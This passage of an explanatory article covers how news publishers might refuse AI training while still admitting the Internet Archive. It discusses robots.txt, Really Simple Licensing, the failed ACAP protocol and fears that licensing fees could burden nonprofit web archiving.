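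A third visitor, a scraper posing as an ordinary browser, never reads the file. The *Courier*'s server sends it the story, and the scraper's operator can sell the text to a developer. To stop the scraper but still admit the Archive, the newspaper would need a hard block with an exception for the Archive. The exception is technically simple because the Archive's crawler identifies itself. Dow Jones, for example, could add the Archive to the list of bots that *The Wall Street Journal* admits.

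The rule also doesn't cover snapshots in the Wayback Machine. The Archive could post the same refusal of AI training at its own address, and cooperative developers would then leave the snapshots out of their training data. Drafts from the IETF group on AI preferences describe a more precise solution, in which a server could send the preference with each page. The Archive could then store the *Courier*'s preference with the story and send it to anyone who requested the snapshot.

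Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025, lets publishers set terms for using their pages instead of only allowing or blocking crawlers. A publisher adds the terms to its robots.txt file, and an AI developer's software can read them before using the pages. The *Courier* could in principle ask developers to pay for training on its articles and let nonprofit archives copy them for free. Yahoo, Reddit and the blogging platform Medium were among the standard's first supporters, but the payments depend on whether AI companies choose to take part.

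Publishers have tried something like this before. In 2006 several of their trade associations proposed the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP) to express more detailed permissions than robots.txt could. They released a first version in November 2007. Critics thought it reflected some publishers' fear of search engines, and the search engines had little reason to adopt it. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said in March 2008 that it didn't fit the way Google's systems worked. No major search engine ever used it, and in 2011 its backers passed it to the standards body IPTC.

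ACAP failed because publishers designed it and crawler operators could ignore it without penalty. A simple opt-out from training has better prospects today because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all pledged to support one. Some of these companies are also defending copyright suits, where it helps them to be able to say that publishers could opt out. A demand for payment is more like ACAP. Developers may agree to pay if courts decide that training on news requires a license, but otherwise they can refuse and do without the pages.

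### Could new rules close the open web?

Techdirt's Mike Masnick worries that publishers will put "toll booths" across the web, charging anyone who wants to archive pages or study them in bulk. Graham says the Archive saves more than a billion URLs (web addresses) a day. A toll of a tenth of a cent per URL would cost it more than $365 million a year, while an AI company might barely notice the same price for the pages it wanted.

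Really Simple Licensing doesn't require publishers to charge archives, but somebody has to write the exception. Masnick thinks many small sites block all scraping without considering archives, because they dislike AI and a service has made blocking easy. Webmasters could overlook archives in the same way if they pasted in standard licensing terms that charged every bot. The people who write those terms could prevent much of the damage by exempting nonprofit archives by default.

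Making legitimate archiving too difficult could also hurt publishers, because readers will turn to less scrupulous services. Albert gives the example of archive.is, which people often use to get around paywalls. Its operator allegedly used a fake visitor check to overwhelm a critic's website with traffic. The Internet Archive removes pages when publishers ask and can negotiate over who sees the rest, but publishers are unlikely to reach such an agreement with archive.is.
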